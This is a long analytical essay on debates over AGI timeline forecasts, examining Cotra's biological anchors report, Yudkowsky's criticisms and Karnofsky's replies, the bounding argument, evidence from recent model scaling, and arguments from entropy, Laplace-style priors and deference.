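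### Karnofsky's replies

Karnofsky replied in December 2021, before the later surveys were available. He first argued that Yudkowsky exaggerated the precision of the match. His own median, about 2060, was forty years away rather than thirty, and he knew several people whose own reading of the same report gave them medians of fifteen years or less. People using the model therefore do not all arrive at the same date. This answers the charge that the report's date comes out the same whatever one believes, but not the charge that each reader adjusts the inputs until the date feels right, which would also be expected to produce a spread from fifteen years to forty.

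He thought a softer complaint would have been fairer, namely that it is a little suspicious for Bio Anchors to fall in the same reasonable-sounding range of "a few decades" as most forecasts before it. He replies that "a few decades" has been a good answer for the last few decades. If AGI arrives between 2025 and 2040, the period he takes Yudkowsky to expect, people who said "a few decades" in 1990 or 2000 were right.

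Karnofsky defends Moravec on the same grounds. In the dialogue, OpenPhil calls Moravec's estimate a vast underestimate that anyone should have seen through. Karnofsky says this isn't his view. He says he and Cotra would have named a later date than Moravec if they had talked to him in 1990, but only because they both adjust towards caution when a claim carries a heavy burden of proof. Most people at the time, he says, thought human-level AI was nowhere close and not worth considering. He finds Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 impressive by comparison, and more so if Yudkowsky is right about the date.

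How impressive Moravec's forecast was depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2030, 42 years after 1988, his estimate of 22 to 32 years was a decent guess. If it arrives in 2060, as Karnofsky expected, his estimate was less than half the actual 72 years. Even a nearly correct date would not vindicate his reasoning, because supercomputers reached his computing figure on schedule and did not become intelligent. Yudkowsky makes a related point to Humbali, that a wide enough range may contain the answer by coincidence.

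Christiano argued that a critic who says a method never works has to compare it with some other method, and that as far as he could tell, forecasts from biology had done relatively well. Oliver Habryka replied that people who forecast well often can't explain their whole method, and that their criticism of other methods is still useful. Christiano accepted this, but he still thought "the trick that never works" was an overstatement without evidence on whether the trick had worked. Christiano's argument is stronger, because Yudkowsky's own 1999 forecast was no better than Moravec's, and Yudkowsky doesn't name a method that did better.

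### What a record of failures can show

Platt's law can weaken the evidence that a forecast date provides. If a person would say "thirty years" whether AGI were ten or sixty years away, their answer is no evidence of when it will arrive. A reader who suspects that a report's headline date was chosen this way should rely on the report's separate steps and ignore the date.

Platt's law can't show that a thirty-year forecast made in 2020 is wrong. If AGI arrives in 2050, that forecast will have been right, even though every earlier thirty-year forecast will have been too early. The past failures also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. A forecast of 2000 made in 1970 and a forecast of 2010 made in 1980 both failed because nobody had built AGI by 2010, and a hundred more forecasts for the same decades would add no further evidence.

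A forecaster can also repeat the same distance every year without making a mistake. One who sees no sign that AGI is getting closer might give it a 2.3% chance of arriving in any given year, which puts her median thirty years away. Each year that passes without AGI gives her no reason to change the 2.3%, so her median would still be thirty years away after a century. The pattern is a fault only in somebody who has evidence that the distance is shrinking, so Yudkowsky's case rests on the signs he saw in 2020 that AGI was getting closer, not on Platt's law.

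The law also doesn't show which way to correct a forecast. Past forecasters mostly named dates that were too early, which would suggest moving Cotra's date later, but Yudkowsky thought it should be earlier. When OpenPhil challenges him, he says that his view of the date comes from his own model, not from the law. Recent forecasts have tended to err in the direction he thought Cotra's did. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts of the previous eighteen months of AI progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected it to be slower than it was. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. But those forecasts were about near-term abilities, and a person can underestimate a year's progress and still be right about the decade in which AGI arrives.

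Yudkowsky accepts some of these limits in his dialogue. When the anonymous forecaster of 2006 protests that Moravec's failure shouldn't count against him, the character Eliezer agrees that an old failure doesn't refute a new argument and justifies only scepticism that better arguments could overcome. He counts the failure anyway because he thinks the newcomer has made nearly the same mistake. The comparison with past forecasts therefore depends on his other objections, about how brains and machines use computation and about new methods. Platt's law adds little to those objections if they succeed, and without them Bio Anchors does not belong with the forecasts that failed.

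Shimi called Platt's law the least important topic in Yudkowsky's dialogue, saying it could be deleted without affecting any of the arguments. He counted six uses of Platt's name in about 20,000 words, and he read the jibe about tunable parameters as a quip because Yudkowsky has the OpenPhil character immediately object to it. Kokotajlo replied that the law still mattered, because if people typically put AGI ten or sixty years away, a result of thirty would give much less reason to suspect that bias had determined Cotra's inputs.

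Shimi is right about the logic of the argument, but he understates how much the law mattered to Yudkowsky, who writes that its persistence was part of his "actual sense of indignation at this whole affair". By Kokotajlo's test, the evidence available in 2020 was mixed. Older predictions were typically 15 to 25 years ahead, and researchers surveyed in 2016 said 45 years, so thirty years was an unremarkable forecast, but not everyone gave it.

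## Whether the estimate is an upper bound on the date

A forecast can be useful even if its central date is wrong, as long as that date marks the late end of the plausible range. Karnofsky defends Bio Anchors on these grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. His argument would still hold if somebody invented a cheaper kind of AI and it arrived early.

### The bounding argument

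The argument runs as follows:

1. A known but wasteful method, training a brain-sized network by trial and error, would produce transformative AI if somebody put enough computation into it. Call that amount C.
2. Somebody will be able to afford C by some year, Y.
3. In the meantime, other people will look for cheaper methods and may find one.
4. So transformative AI will probably arrive by about Y, and it would be surprising if it arrived much later.

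The biological anchors estimate can serve as a soft upper bound on the date because it assumes one slow way of building advanced AI, and developers may find a faster one. The date could still be later if the slow method doesn't work, or if developers need more than computation to use it.

In a section of her report on transformative AI that arrives by a different path, Cotra argues that by the time one route is affordable, it is plausible that "somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route". Karnofsky quotes this argument at length in his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. Cotra applies it to a group of narrower systems and to kinds of AI that do not descend from modern machine learning. If the big-model route works and she has estimated its cost correctly, her probabilities for each year should be too low, because they leave out every other route.

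But she did not present the result as a bound. She thought many other possible errors in her model made its probabilities too high, so it was unclear whether they were underestimates overall. Some of her technical advisers remained fairly confident that they were underestimates. She read the output as "a rough central estimate for when TAI will be developed", and admitted that she was mentally combining many considerations that a more careful analysis would treat separately. Alexander noticed the same compromise in *Biological Anchors*, which also gives reasons to treat the cost of the single training run as a lower bound and settles on the middle.

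Karnofsky's complaint that Yudkowsky's dialogue leaves out Cotra's other routes is fair, but it was also fair for Yudkowsky to criticize 2050 as a median, because Cotra presented it as one.

Cotra also thought the model would overestimate the chance of TAI by a date as near as 2025, since a few years is too short to assemble datasets, test systems for robustness and satisfy regulators. She expected it to underestimate the chance by a date like 2075, because people would probably have found an entirely different path by then. On her account, the model works better as a bound for later dates.

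### Karnofsky's three dates

Karnofsky gives a probability for each of three years, along with the range within which he could sympathise with somebody who disagreed.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | Two in three | One in three to 90% |

Holden Karnofsky would be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most subjects he would mean a 60% to 65% probability by that, but he goes lower here because he thinks the claim carries a burden of proof. By 2060, in Cotra's model, developers could afford to train networks ten times the size of a brain on tasks that take an enormous amount of computation to attempt even once. They would also have had forty years to improve their algorithms and collect data, about as long as the time between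 the 1983 Apple IIe home computer and his essay.

For 2100, he adds that the eighty years until then are longer than programmable digital computers had existed when he wrote. He also says that by then people will be able to afford as many computations as all the animals in history performed. Under Cotra's price and spending assumptions alone, the largest training run in 2100 would be about 50,000 times too small for that, so the claim holds only if better methods count as extra computation.

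For 2036, Karnofsky argued against overconfidence in both directions. Some AI researchers he knew thought the giant training runs were unnecessary, and profitable products could attract investment that would speed up progress. But every case he had heard for such an early date needed several uncertain things to go right. Fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right training data, and he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different kind of AI in that time.

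The ranges include both a 25% and a 75% chance of TAI by 2060, though people who hold those two views would plan very differently. The bound mainly excludes the view that the chance of TAI this century is negligible. Karnofsky wanted it for that purpose, to decide how seriously to take the idea that this could be the most important century in history.

### What Karnofsky concedes

He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the model as a picture of the future:

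- TAI almost certainly won't arrive by blind trial and error on very long tasks. He expects narrow systems to prove useful, attract money and generate data, and then take on broader work until some combination of them can automate much of science. There may never be one decisive training run.
- Computation probably isn't the only major obstacle. Developers also need researchers, experiments and a way to let a system attempt the key task a huge number of times.
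- The date could be much earlier or later for reasons that the model leaves out. Trial and error may be unable to teach some tasks, while an idea from neuroscience could make most of the training unnecessary.
- Cotra did not try to include every major factor, as Karnofsky understands climate scientists to do when they predict temperatures.
- The size of the brain and the growth rates of spending, hardware and algorithms are all very uncertain, and she treats the growth rates very simply.

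A method that needs less computation would make the date earlier, so the estimate could still be an upper bound. The date could be later than the estimate if there are obstacles other than computation, or if no amount of training can teach some of the tasks.

A slower fall in the price of computation would also delay Y. Barnett, who had tested Platt's law on past forecasts, pointed out that Cotra assumed the computation a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, though the recent figure was closer to 3.5. Karnofsky answered in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that Cotra had also run the model with a 3.5-year doubling time, several other cautious assumptions, and a limit on FLOP per dollar of 10,000 times the present level, compared with ten million times in her main analysis. The cautious version still gave a 50% chance by 2100, and only the evolution anchor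 on its own gave less.

Karnofsky thought the cautious assumptions went too far, because slower hardware progress would push people to work harder on software. The result under those assumptions supports his statement about 2100 better than his statement about 2060. The median is nearly fifty years later than in the main analysis, so a mid-century bound depends heavily on hardware prices continuing to fall quickly.

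### Whether the known route would work

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the OpenPhil character asks whether the calculation at least provides a soft upper bound. The character Eliezer answers that this assumes the design could produce human intelligence at all, an assumption he finds "not only tentative but probably false". Karnofsky says this is the only passage in the dialogue that addresses his argument. He doesn't think the exact GPT design would produce TAI either, but he thinks something close to it would be a strong contender, especially with decades of further work. He calls this modified claim "tentative and probably true".

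Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on this disagreement. Let *p* be the probability that the route works at a feasible scale. If developers have everything else they need, then

P(TAI by year y) ≥ p × P(the route is affordable by year y, if it works)

Cotra set *p* at 90%, and her results of 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100 already include it. A reader who accepts the rest of her model but prefers a different *p* can divide her results by 0.9 and multiply by that *p*.

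| Chance that the route works | Minimum chance of TAI by 2052 | Minimum chance of TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (Cotra) | 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 42% | 67% |
| 50% | 28% | 44% |
| 25% | 14% | 22% |

These are minimums because TAI could also arrive by a route the model ignores. Someone who gives even odds to the route the model covers is close to the lower end of Karnofsky's range for 2060. Someone who gives it 25% learns little from the model and has to estimate the chances of other routes in some other way.

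Yudkowsky supports his doubt by comparing Cotra's estimate with Moravec's. Computers reached the computing power in Moravec's estimate, but nobody knew what program to run on them. By Cotra's estimate, training takes about ten trillion times the computation he had in mind, so anyone who had treated Moravec's figure as an upper bound would have been wrong by that factor.

The comparison shows that an amount of computation doesn't set an upper bound on the date unless someone has a method that can use it. Moravec had no such method, but Cotra had a candidate in 2020, since neural networks were measurably improving as people trained them with more computation. It was unclear how long this improvement would continue.

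### Would a scaled-up GPT stall?

Yudkowsky mostly expected that if somebody scaled the exact GPT design up to Cotra's estimate of the brain's size and trained it by the methods of the time, its errors would stop shrinking not far beyond GPT-3's level. He guessed it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better." He wrote this in 2021, before GPT-4 existed, and didn't say how good he expected GPT-4 to be.

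Nobody has trained a network as large as Cotra's brain-sized one, which would have 3 × 10^14 parameters, more than a thousand times as many as GPT-3. But if errors level off a little beyond GPT-3, training runs of intermediate size should show signs of it.

The most useful case is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Its main improvement came from a larger pretraining run, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who tried the model early, said this phase used about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10^25 FLOP. On these figures, GPT-4.5 used several hundred times as much computation as GPT-3, but about 50,000 times less than Cotra's short-horizon anchor.

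OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 with two of its other models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. GPT-4o was its standard model of 2024. OpenAI had trained o3-mini, a small reasoning model, with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini, with most reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
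| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |

More pretraining clearly helped, so performance had not plateaued at GPT-4's level. But the small reasoning model beat the much larger one on both tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 also differ in data and other parts of their training, so size may not explain the whole gap between them.

The curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small Transformers would predict a modest improvement. Ten times the computation removes about 19% of the avoidable error, and the next factor of ten removes 19% of what remains. Each further gain of the same size therefore takes more computation, but progress doesn't stop at any particular model. In November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind said that better pretraining had produced as large a jump between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 as his team had ever seen. He was praising his own company's product and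 did not say how much of the jump came from a larger training run.

DeepSeek's experiments separate reinforcement learning from pretraining more cleanly. In 2025 the company trained the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 further, using only reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check. During this training its score on the same mathematics competition rose from about 16% to 71%. Part of the gain came from the much longer reasoning the model had learned to write out before answering.

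Yudkowsky's prediction about the exact GPT design is still untested at brain size, and the intermediate runs suggest diminishing returns rather than a stall. The prediction has held up less well as an objection to the bounding argument. The best models of 2026 are far beyond GPT-4, and companies built them by adding reinforcement learning and reasoning to large neural networks still trained by gradient descent. This is close to the modified claim that Karnofsky defended. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Cotra with getting the scaling hypothesis right, which holds that larger networks with more training will keep becoming more capable.

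Reasoning models use computation differently from the training whose computation Cotra estimated. That counts against her estimate of C but not against the bound, which allows for people finding better methods. However, these results do not establish that the same method is enough to reach TAI.

### A trillion times more computation

The case for the bound is stronger if it does not depend on one design. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, where OOM stands for order of magnitude, imagines that a fairy made all computers a trillion times faster in 2016, with memory to match. A project that used 10^23 FLOP in the real world could then use 10^35. He asks what people could have built by the end of 2020 with the ideas they had, and suggests five projects:

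- **OmegaStar** is a brain-sized version of AlphaStar. It trains on the roughly 30,000 games in the online shop Steam, and also learns to predict text and video.
- **Amp(GPT-7)** is a language model with 10^17 parameters. Many copies of it divide up a task and check one another's work, like clerks in a bureaucracy, and developers repeatedly select the best of 50,000 such bureaucracies.
- **Crystal Nights** evolves creatures in a detailed virtual world. Its designers would have to be a million times more efficient than natural evolution, by Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP.
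- **Skunkworks** searches automatically through engineering designs and tests each one in a detailed simulation.
- **Neuromorph** starts from a rough scan of a human brain, fills in the missing details at random and searches for versions that learn.

Kokotajlo put the chance that TAI would result at 90%, and said he would have put it at 99% if he hadn't allowed for other people's disagreement. After talking to readers, he lowered his estimate to 80%. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%. He calculated that raising this to 80% would bring her median forward by about ten years, to around 2040. In the worked example for the medium-horizon anchor, 10^35 FLOP becomes affordable in about 2047, so anyone who accepts his 80% has a much firmer upper bound at mid-century than Cotra does.

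The failures of the five projects would not be independent. OmegaStar and Crystal Nights both depend on whether games and virtual worlds can teach skills that are useful outside them, and Amp(GPT-7) and OmegaStar both depend on networks continuing to improve as they grow. The chance that all five fail is therefore higher than the roughly 3% it would be if each had an even chance of success and their failures were independent.

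One reviewer of the post accepted that the question was valuable but complained that Kokotajlo had mostly described how much computation each project would use, leaving readers to assume that so much computation must produce something powerful. The reviewer also noted that people could already try the selection step of Amp(GPT-7) on a smaller scale with GPT-3, and wondered why nobody had.

Another reader proposed testing Neuromorph on the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each, with the same detail per neuron, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost around $3. The reader asked why nobody had used the method to produce something as capable as a worm if it can produce a human-level mind. Kokotajlo answered that worms may be harder to simulate per neuron than people, because a worm's genes can specify each neuron individually. He didn't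 know whether anyone had seriously tried, but he became less confident in Neuromorph.

He also described ways 10^35 FLOP might not be enough. The gains from scale could end, as he thought might have happened with LSTMs. Useful skills might require training on very long tasks regardless of the method, which would make Cotra's longer horizons unavoidable. He considered a shortage of data too, but expected it to delay TAI by only a couple of years.

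### Data as a rival bottleneck

In a comment on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, greghb argued that the possible lack of suitable training data deserved far more weight. greghb thought GPT-3's developers had been lucky because its task was to predict the next word, and people had already written an enormous amount of text for it to learn from. If text contained too little of what a transformative system must learn, greghb argued, more computation would not help, and nobody knew what data would. Cotra had said her probabilities should be somewhat lower to allow for missing datasets and environments, the simulated or real settings in which a system trains, but she had not estimated how much lower.

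Kokotajlo replied that companies can usually buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on one training run could spend $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to build environments and collect examples. People also become intelligent with far less data than language models use. He added that the 10% probability Cotra gave to training failing regardless of scale already covered a severe data shortage, and that anyone who thought it too small could raise it.

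Greghb argued that buying data looks easy because researchers have mostly attempted tasks for which it is easy. Evolution has made a person's brain highly developed by birth, so the small amount of data a child needs is little evidence of how much a Transformer needs. Greghb, who worked on language benchmarks, thought the field lacked a good way to measure general understanding of language, so nobody could train directly for it. A model that learned physics, for example, would be better at predicting the answers at the back of a physics textbook, but greghb doubted that the available text contained enough information to teach it physics.

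Karnofsky agreed with greghb on most of the specific points and called this "one of the most compelling objections to Bio Anchors", stronger than the ones Yudkowsky had concentrated on. He still accepted the report's approximate numbers. He expected that once computation was plentiful, money and effort would move to whatever was holding progress back, and that several decades would be a long time to solve the problem. The internet would keep growing, and companies could record researchers' work or design products that collect data. He thought science and engineering were especially suitable for this because much of the work leaves a digital record. He also suggested that AI systems could learn by competing with one another, much as people had.

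The doubt about physics has not held up well. Models now correctly answer most questions on GPQA, which includes graduate-level physics. Companies also pay specialists to write problems and build training environments, much as Kokotajlo proposed. But reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Feedback is slower and vaguer in many valuable jobs, such as running a long research project.

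A shortage of data can push the bound back. If developers need ten more years to build the right environments after the computation becomes affordable, the latest plausible date moves from Y to Y + 10, but if they start building early enough, it does not move. If nobody can build environments for some essential skill, Y is no longer a bound. The long periods in Karnofsky's forecast allow for a delay of a decade or two, and his one-in-three chance that TAI does not arrive by 2100 allows for the possibility that nobody can build the necessary environments.

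### The dilemma that Yudkowsky concedes

Yudkowsky says that Cotra's method gives almost no information about when AGI will arrive, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that her estimated date is predictably too late.

He bases the second claim on his view that the requirement keeps falling as researchers learn more, so they will find something cheaper than the method whose cost Cotra estimated. The OpenPhil character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* then presents a dilemma:

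- If the big-model route would work at roughly the estimated cost, cheaper methods will probably arrive first. The date is then likely to be too late, but it is also a soft upper bound and therefore informative.
- If our ignorance means that AGI will need many more orders of magnitude of computation than the estimate allows for, the date is not an upper bound. But then nobody can say in advance that it is too late.

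Yudkowsky's character admits that "there's some justice to that" and revises his opinion, now saying that the biological estimate, on its own terms, would be very little evidence about when AGI will arrive. Separately, he thinks Cotra's distribution is too late, based on his own model of AI progress.

Yudkowsky's revised position is consistent. If somebody drew the year 2050 out of a hat, the draw would be no evidence about AGI, but a person who expected AGI in 2035 could still say that 2050 was too late. However, Yudkowsky has given up the claim that Cotra's own reasoning shows her date to be too late. That claim requires a future method to need less compute than the big-model route, and the comparison makes sense only if the big-model route would work with some amount of compute. He now says it probably wouldn't, so he has to defend an earlier date on other grounds, and the dialogue gives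 only a partial account of them.

Past forecasts also show the risk of assuming that methods needing less compute will arrive in time. The OpenPhil character asks why the same reasoning would not have led Yudkowsky to tell Moravec in 1988 that AGI would come before 2010. Yudkowsky gives this some weight. As a teenager he argued that AGI would arrive before Moravec's date, and he wore a "Singularity 2005" T-shirt to a science fiction convention. He now thinks the right answer at the time was "I don't know."

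Karnofsky's argument is also limited because an upper bound gives nobody a reason to expect AI later than they already do. The bound is useful mainly to people who, unlike Yudkowsky, started out expecting TAI after 2100. In his *Reply*, Karnofsky accepts that Bio Anchors offers no argument against somebody who expects AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology. His case against Yudkowsky's earlier dates is that he has seen no strong arguments for them. He also doubts that a new paradigm will dominate by 2040, because neural networks had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade.

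## Whether uncertainty justifies a wide spread of dates

Yudkowsky accepts that forecasters who can't agree on how much computation AGI needs, or on whether the known route would work, have good reason to spread their probability over many years. But he rejects the claim that a person who doubts an early date should therefore name a later one. In his dialogue, he gives this claim to Humbali, an invented character who urges Eliezer to be humbler.

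### The argument from entropy

Humbali relies on entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If p is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year, then

entropy = −(sum over all years of p × log₂ p)

and the unit is the bit. A forecaster who is certain of one year has an entropy of zero. One who spreads her probability evenly over 32 years has 5 bits, and one who spreads it evenly over 64 years has 6. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Humbali argues as follows:

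1. Eliezer's median is earlier than Open Philanthropy's, so he puts more probability into each year in which AGI might arrive.
2. His distribution therefore has lower entropy.
3. To the extent that he might be wrong, he should move towards a distribution with higher entropy.
4. So he should move his median later, towards 2050.

The first two steps hold for simple distributions. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI, if it has not arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving each year. The forecast is then an exponential distribution, and if its median is m years away, the probability that AGI has still not arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m). A median of 10 years gives an entropy of about 5.3 bits, and a median of 30 years gives about 6.9.

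In the dialogue, Yudkowsky asks Humbali about a forecaster who notes that our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and guesses that it will take about as long again. An exponential distribution with a median of 50,000 years has 17.6 bits of entropy, so by Humbali's standard this forecaster is extremely humble. But she is also 98.6% sure that nobody will build AGI in the next thousand years, and Humbali admits he would call her overconfident.

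A forecast that puts nearly all its probability on distant dates can have high entropy and still make a bold claim about the near future. Entropy also depends on how time is measured. On a logarithmic scale, where the step from 1 to 10 years is as long as the step from 10 to 100, all exponential distributions have the same shape and the same entropy. Later forecasts look humbler only if time is measured in years, and Humbali gives no reason to measure it that way.

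He falls back on the claim that a median of about 30 years expresses as much uncertainty as anybody could have, since an earlier median would imply that AGI will probably arrive within 30 years and a later one that it probably won't. But a 30-year median only shows that the forecaster is undecided about whether AGI will arrive within 30 years. A person with a median of 10 years is just as undecided about whether it will arrive within 10.

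### What doubt does to a median

Someone who doubts her own forecast can give part of her probability to a different one. If she gives the alternative a weight of w, the probability that AGI has not arrived after t years is

(1 − w) × 2^(−t/m) + w × 2^(−t/a)

where m is the median of her original forecast and a is the median of the alternative. Her new median is the t at which this equals one half. The table starts from a median of 10 years and shows what happens when she gives 30% of the weight to other views.

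| Where the 30% goes | New median | Chance of AGI within 5 years | Chance of no AGI after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (the original forecast) | 10 years | 29% | 6% |
| A 30-year median | 13.3 years | 24% | 16% |
| A 5-year median | 8.0 years | 36% | 4% |
| Half to each | 10.2 years | 30% | 10% |

She doubts her model equally in the last three cases, but her median moves later, earlier or hardly at all, depending on the alternative. Doubting her model can even lower the entropy of her forecast, making it more definite about the date. The five-year alternative shortens her average wait from 14.4 years to 12.3. An exponential distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution of waiting times with the same average, and one with an average of 12.3 years has about 0.2 bits less than her original forecast. The mixture has that same average but is not exponential, so its entropy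 is lower still.

Humbali therefore needs a reason to treat a later date as the alternative. He says Open Philanthropy's distribution is the base rate, the estimate people should fall back on when they distrust their own reasoning. But in the scene set in 1988, he says the same of Moravec's forecast of 2010. In the 2006 scene, he admits that Moravec's estimate used the wrong quantity and proposes to keep the median at 10^43 operations and widen the range around it. Yudkowsky answers that one thing can supply a base rate for another only if the two are similar enough, and he denies that biology and AI research are.

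He also points out that anyone can worry about being wrong, but it is harder to see in which direction. The question "But what if you're wrong?" sounds just as forceful after a person has corrected her view. If it were a reason to move from 10 years to 13, it would be a reason to move again from 13, with no obvious place to stop.

Yudkowsky does move his own dates a little later because events have tended to take longer than he guessed. Unlike Humbali's general doubt, this record of errors in one direction is evidence about which way to correct.

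### Starting from ignorance

A more careful way to find a neutral starting point is to consider how long people have been trying to build AGI. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) of Open Philanthropy imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how many researchers and how much computation have gone into AI, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asked what probability this person should assign to AGI being built by a given year. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

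Davidson started from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and assumed beforehand that every value of that chance was equally likely. Under his rule, after n failures in a row, the next trial has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. Davidson counted 64 years of failure to build AGI, which gives a 1 in 66 chance for the following year and about 20% by 2036.

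He thought this was too high, because the rule also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research. So he let the chance in the first year be 1/X and chose X by judgement. With his preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower the estimate, the chance that AGI arrives within the next k years, after n years of failure, is

k / (X + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2, and it gives a chance of 16/81, or 20%, for the 16 years to 2036. Davidson preferred values of X between 100 and 1,000, based on other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and on inventions that transformed work and society. With X = 300, the chance by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

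Besides calendar years, Davidson defined trials as percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computation used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so the years up to 2036 would contain many more trials under these definitions, which raises the probability of AGI by then.

| What counts as a trial | Low first-trial chance | Central | High | High, with research starting in 2000 |
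|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

For his overall estimate he gave each kind of trial an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failures so far. This gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036, and between 5% and 35% by 2100.

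Treating research as a series of trials with a fixed chance of success is artificial. Davidson answers that the trials need not be real, because the method amounts to choosing a distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and his results depend more on his inputs than on the shape of that distribution. Those inputs, which he calls highly subjective, are a bigger weakness. For example, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 94% chance of arriving in the next thousand years if the trials began in 1956, but only 2% if they began 50,000 years ago, as Yudkowsky's imaginary forecaster assumes. Few people would count the Stone Age as failed AI research, but excluding it requires a judgement about AI and can't be justified by ignorance alone.

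Davidson's central estimate doesn't help Humbali either. Its median is after 2100, far beyond the thirty years that Humbali considers humble. It is also meant as a starting point, since it leaves out all evidence of how close researchers have come to AGI. His most useful result is that, in his framework, someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% can't justify this mainly by the failures since 1956. They must have expected, before the research started, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

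### Deferring to other forecasters

Humbali also argues that anyone who isn't infinitely arrogant should move at least a little towards what other people think. Yudkowsky says that reading Open Philanthropy's report did not change his estimate at all, and defends this in several ways.

Yudkowsky's main reason for not deferring to people who disagree with him is his own history. He noticed as a teenager that AGI would matter enormously, many years before most of the people who now argue with him about it, and he thinks they are still behind. He invokes what he calls the Law of Continued Failure, which holds that if the people around him were going to be sensible now, they should have been sensible already. He says arguments can sway him, but that the existence of Humbali, his fictional critic, "is not an argument unto me".

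Yudkowsky also asks whom he is supposed to defer to. If respecting other people required deferring to them, he would have to poll everyone on Earth. Humbali finds that absurd and explains that he means himself and the people he spends time with, especially those of slightly higher status, whom he calls credible. Yudkowsky adds that an older person has seen many such groups come and go and could defer to other ones.

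This argument works against Humbali, who defers to his friends. If they have all adjusted their views towards one another, their agreement is much less evidence than their number suggests. The argument is weaker against deferring to people who have studied the question carefully. Noticing early that a subject matters is also a different skill from dating an event, and Yudkowsky's published date, 2020, was wrong. His record gives him reason to trust his judgement that AGI is important, but not much reason to trust his timing over Cotra's.

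Judging by later surveys, deferring to experts would not have served him well. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 put their 50% date at 2059, and those surveyed a year later put it at 2047, which is closer to his view. This does not show that he was right, but anyone who had adopted the 2059 date would soon have had to give it up.

Yudkowsky's median would move little unless he gave Cotra's view substantial weight. A forecaster with a 10-year median who gives 10% weight to a forecast with a 30-year median moves her median by only eleven months. To reach Cotra's date, Yudkowsky would have to accept her reasoning, and Humbali offers no argument for that reasoning.

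### The burden of proof

Karnofsky also moves his dates later, and he has a better reason than Humbali does. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he says that he and Cotra both adjust their forecasts conservatively for generic "burden of proof" reasons, and that he does so more than she does. He sees Bio Anchors as a tool for moving people away from where they would otherwise start, which for most of them is the intuition that transformative AI is far off. That is a specific alternative with a later date than the model's, so giving it some weight moves the median later.

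He cut the probability of transformative AI by 2060 from 60–65% to 50%, which is equivalent to giving about 17% to 23% weight to a view on which it certainly won't arrive by then.

Karnofsky had argued that people set the burden of proof too high. In an August 2021 blog essay, he accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but denied that transformative AI within a few decades is as extraordinary a claim as it sounds. He repeated the point in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). In it he described Davidson's work as mainly a rebuttal of the idea that there is a "giant burden of proof".

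The amount of evidence needed to justify a forecast depends on the starting probability. Suppose a person starts from Davidson's 20% chance of transformative AI by 2100, or odds of one to four. To reach Karnofsky's two in three, she needs evidence that is eight times as likely if transformative AI arrives this century as if it doesn't. If she starts from one in a thousand, she needs evidence about two thousand times as likely. Cotra's report might plausibly supply a factor of eight for someone who finds most of it convincing, but no argument built on so many rough guesses could supply two thousand.

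In the same email, Karnofsky says that expert surveys, the forecasting site Metaculus and simple extrapolations of economic growth also point to this century. He thinks there are almost no specific arguments for a date after 2100. He names one exception, the economist Robin Hanson, who expects AI to take longer but also expects software copies of human brains to transform the economy. This weakens Karnofsky's own adjustment a little. If hardly anybody has a good argument for a very late date, the case for adjusting toward later dates rests mostly on the sense that enormous changes are rare. That sense is reasonable, but people can easily count it twice, first when choosing cautious inputs to a model and again when adjusting its output.

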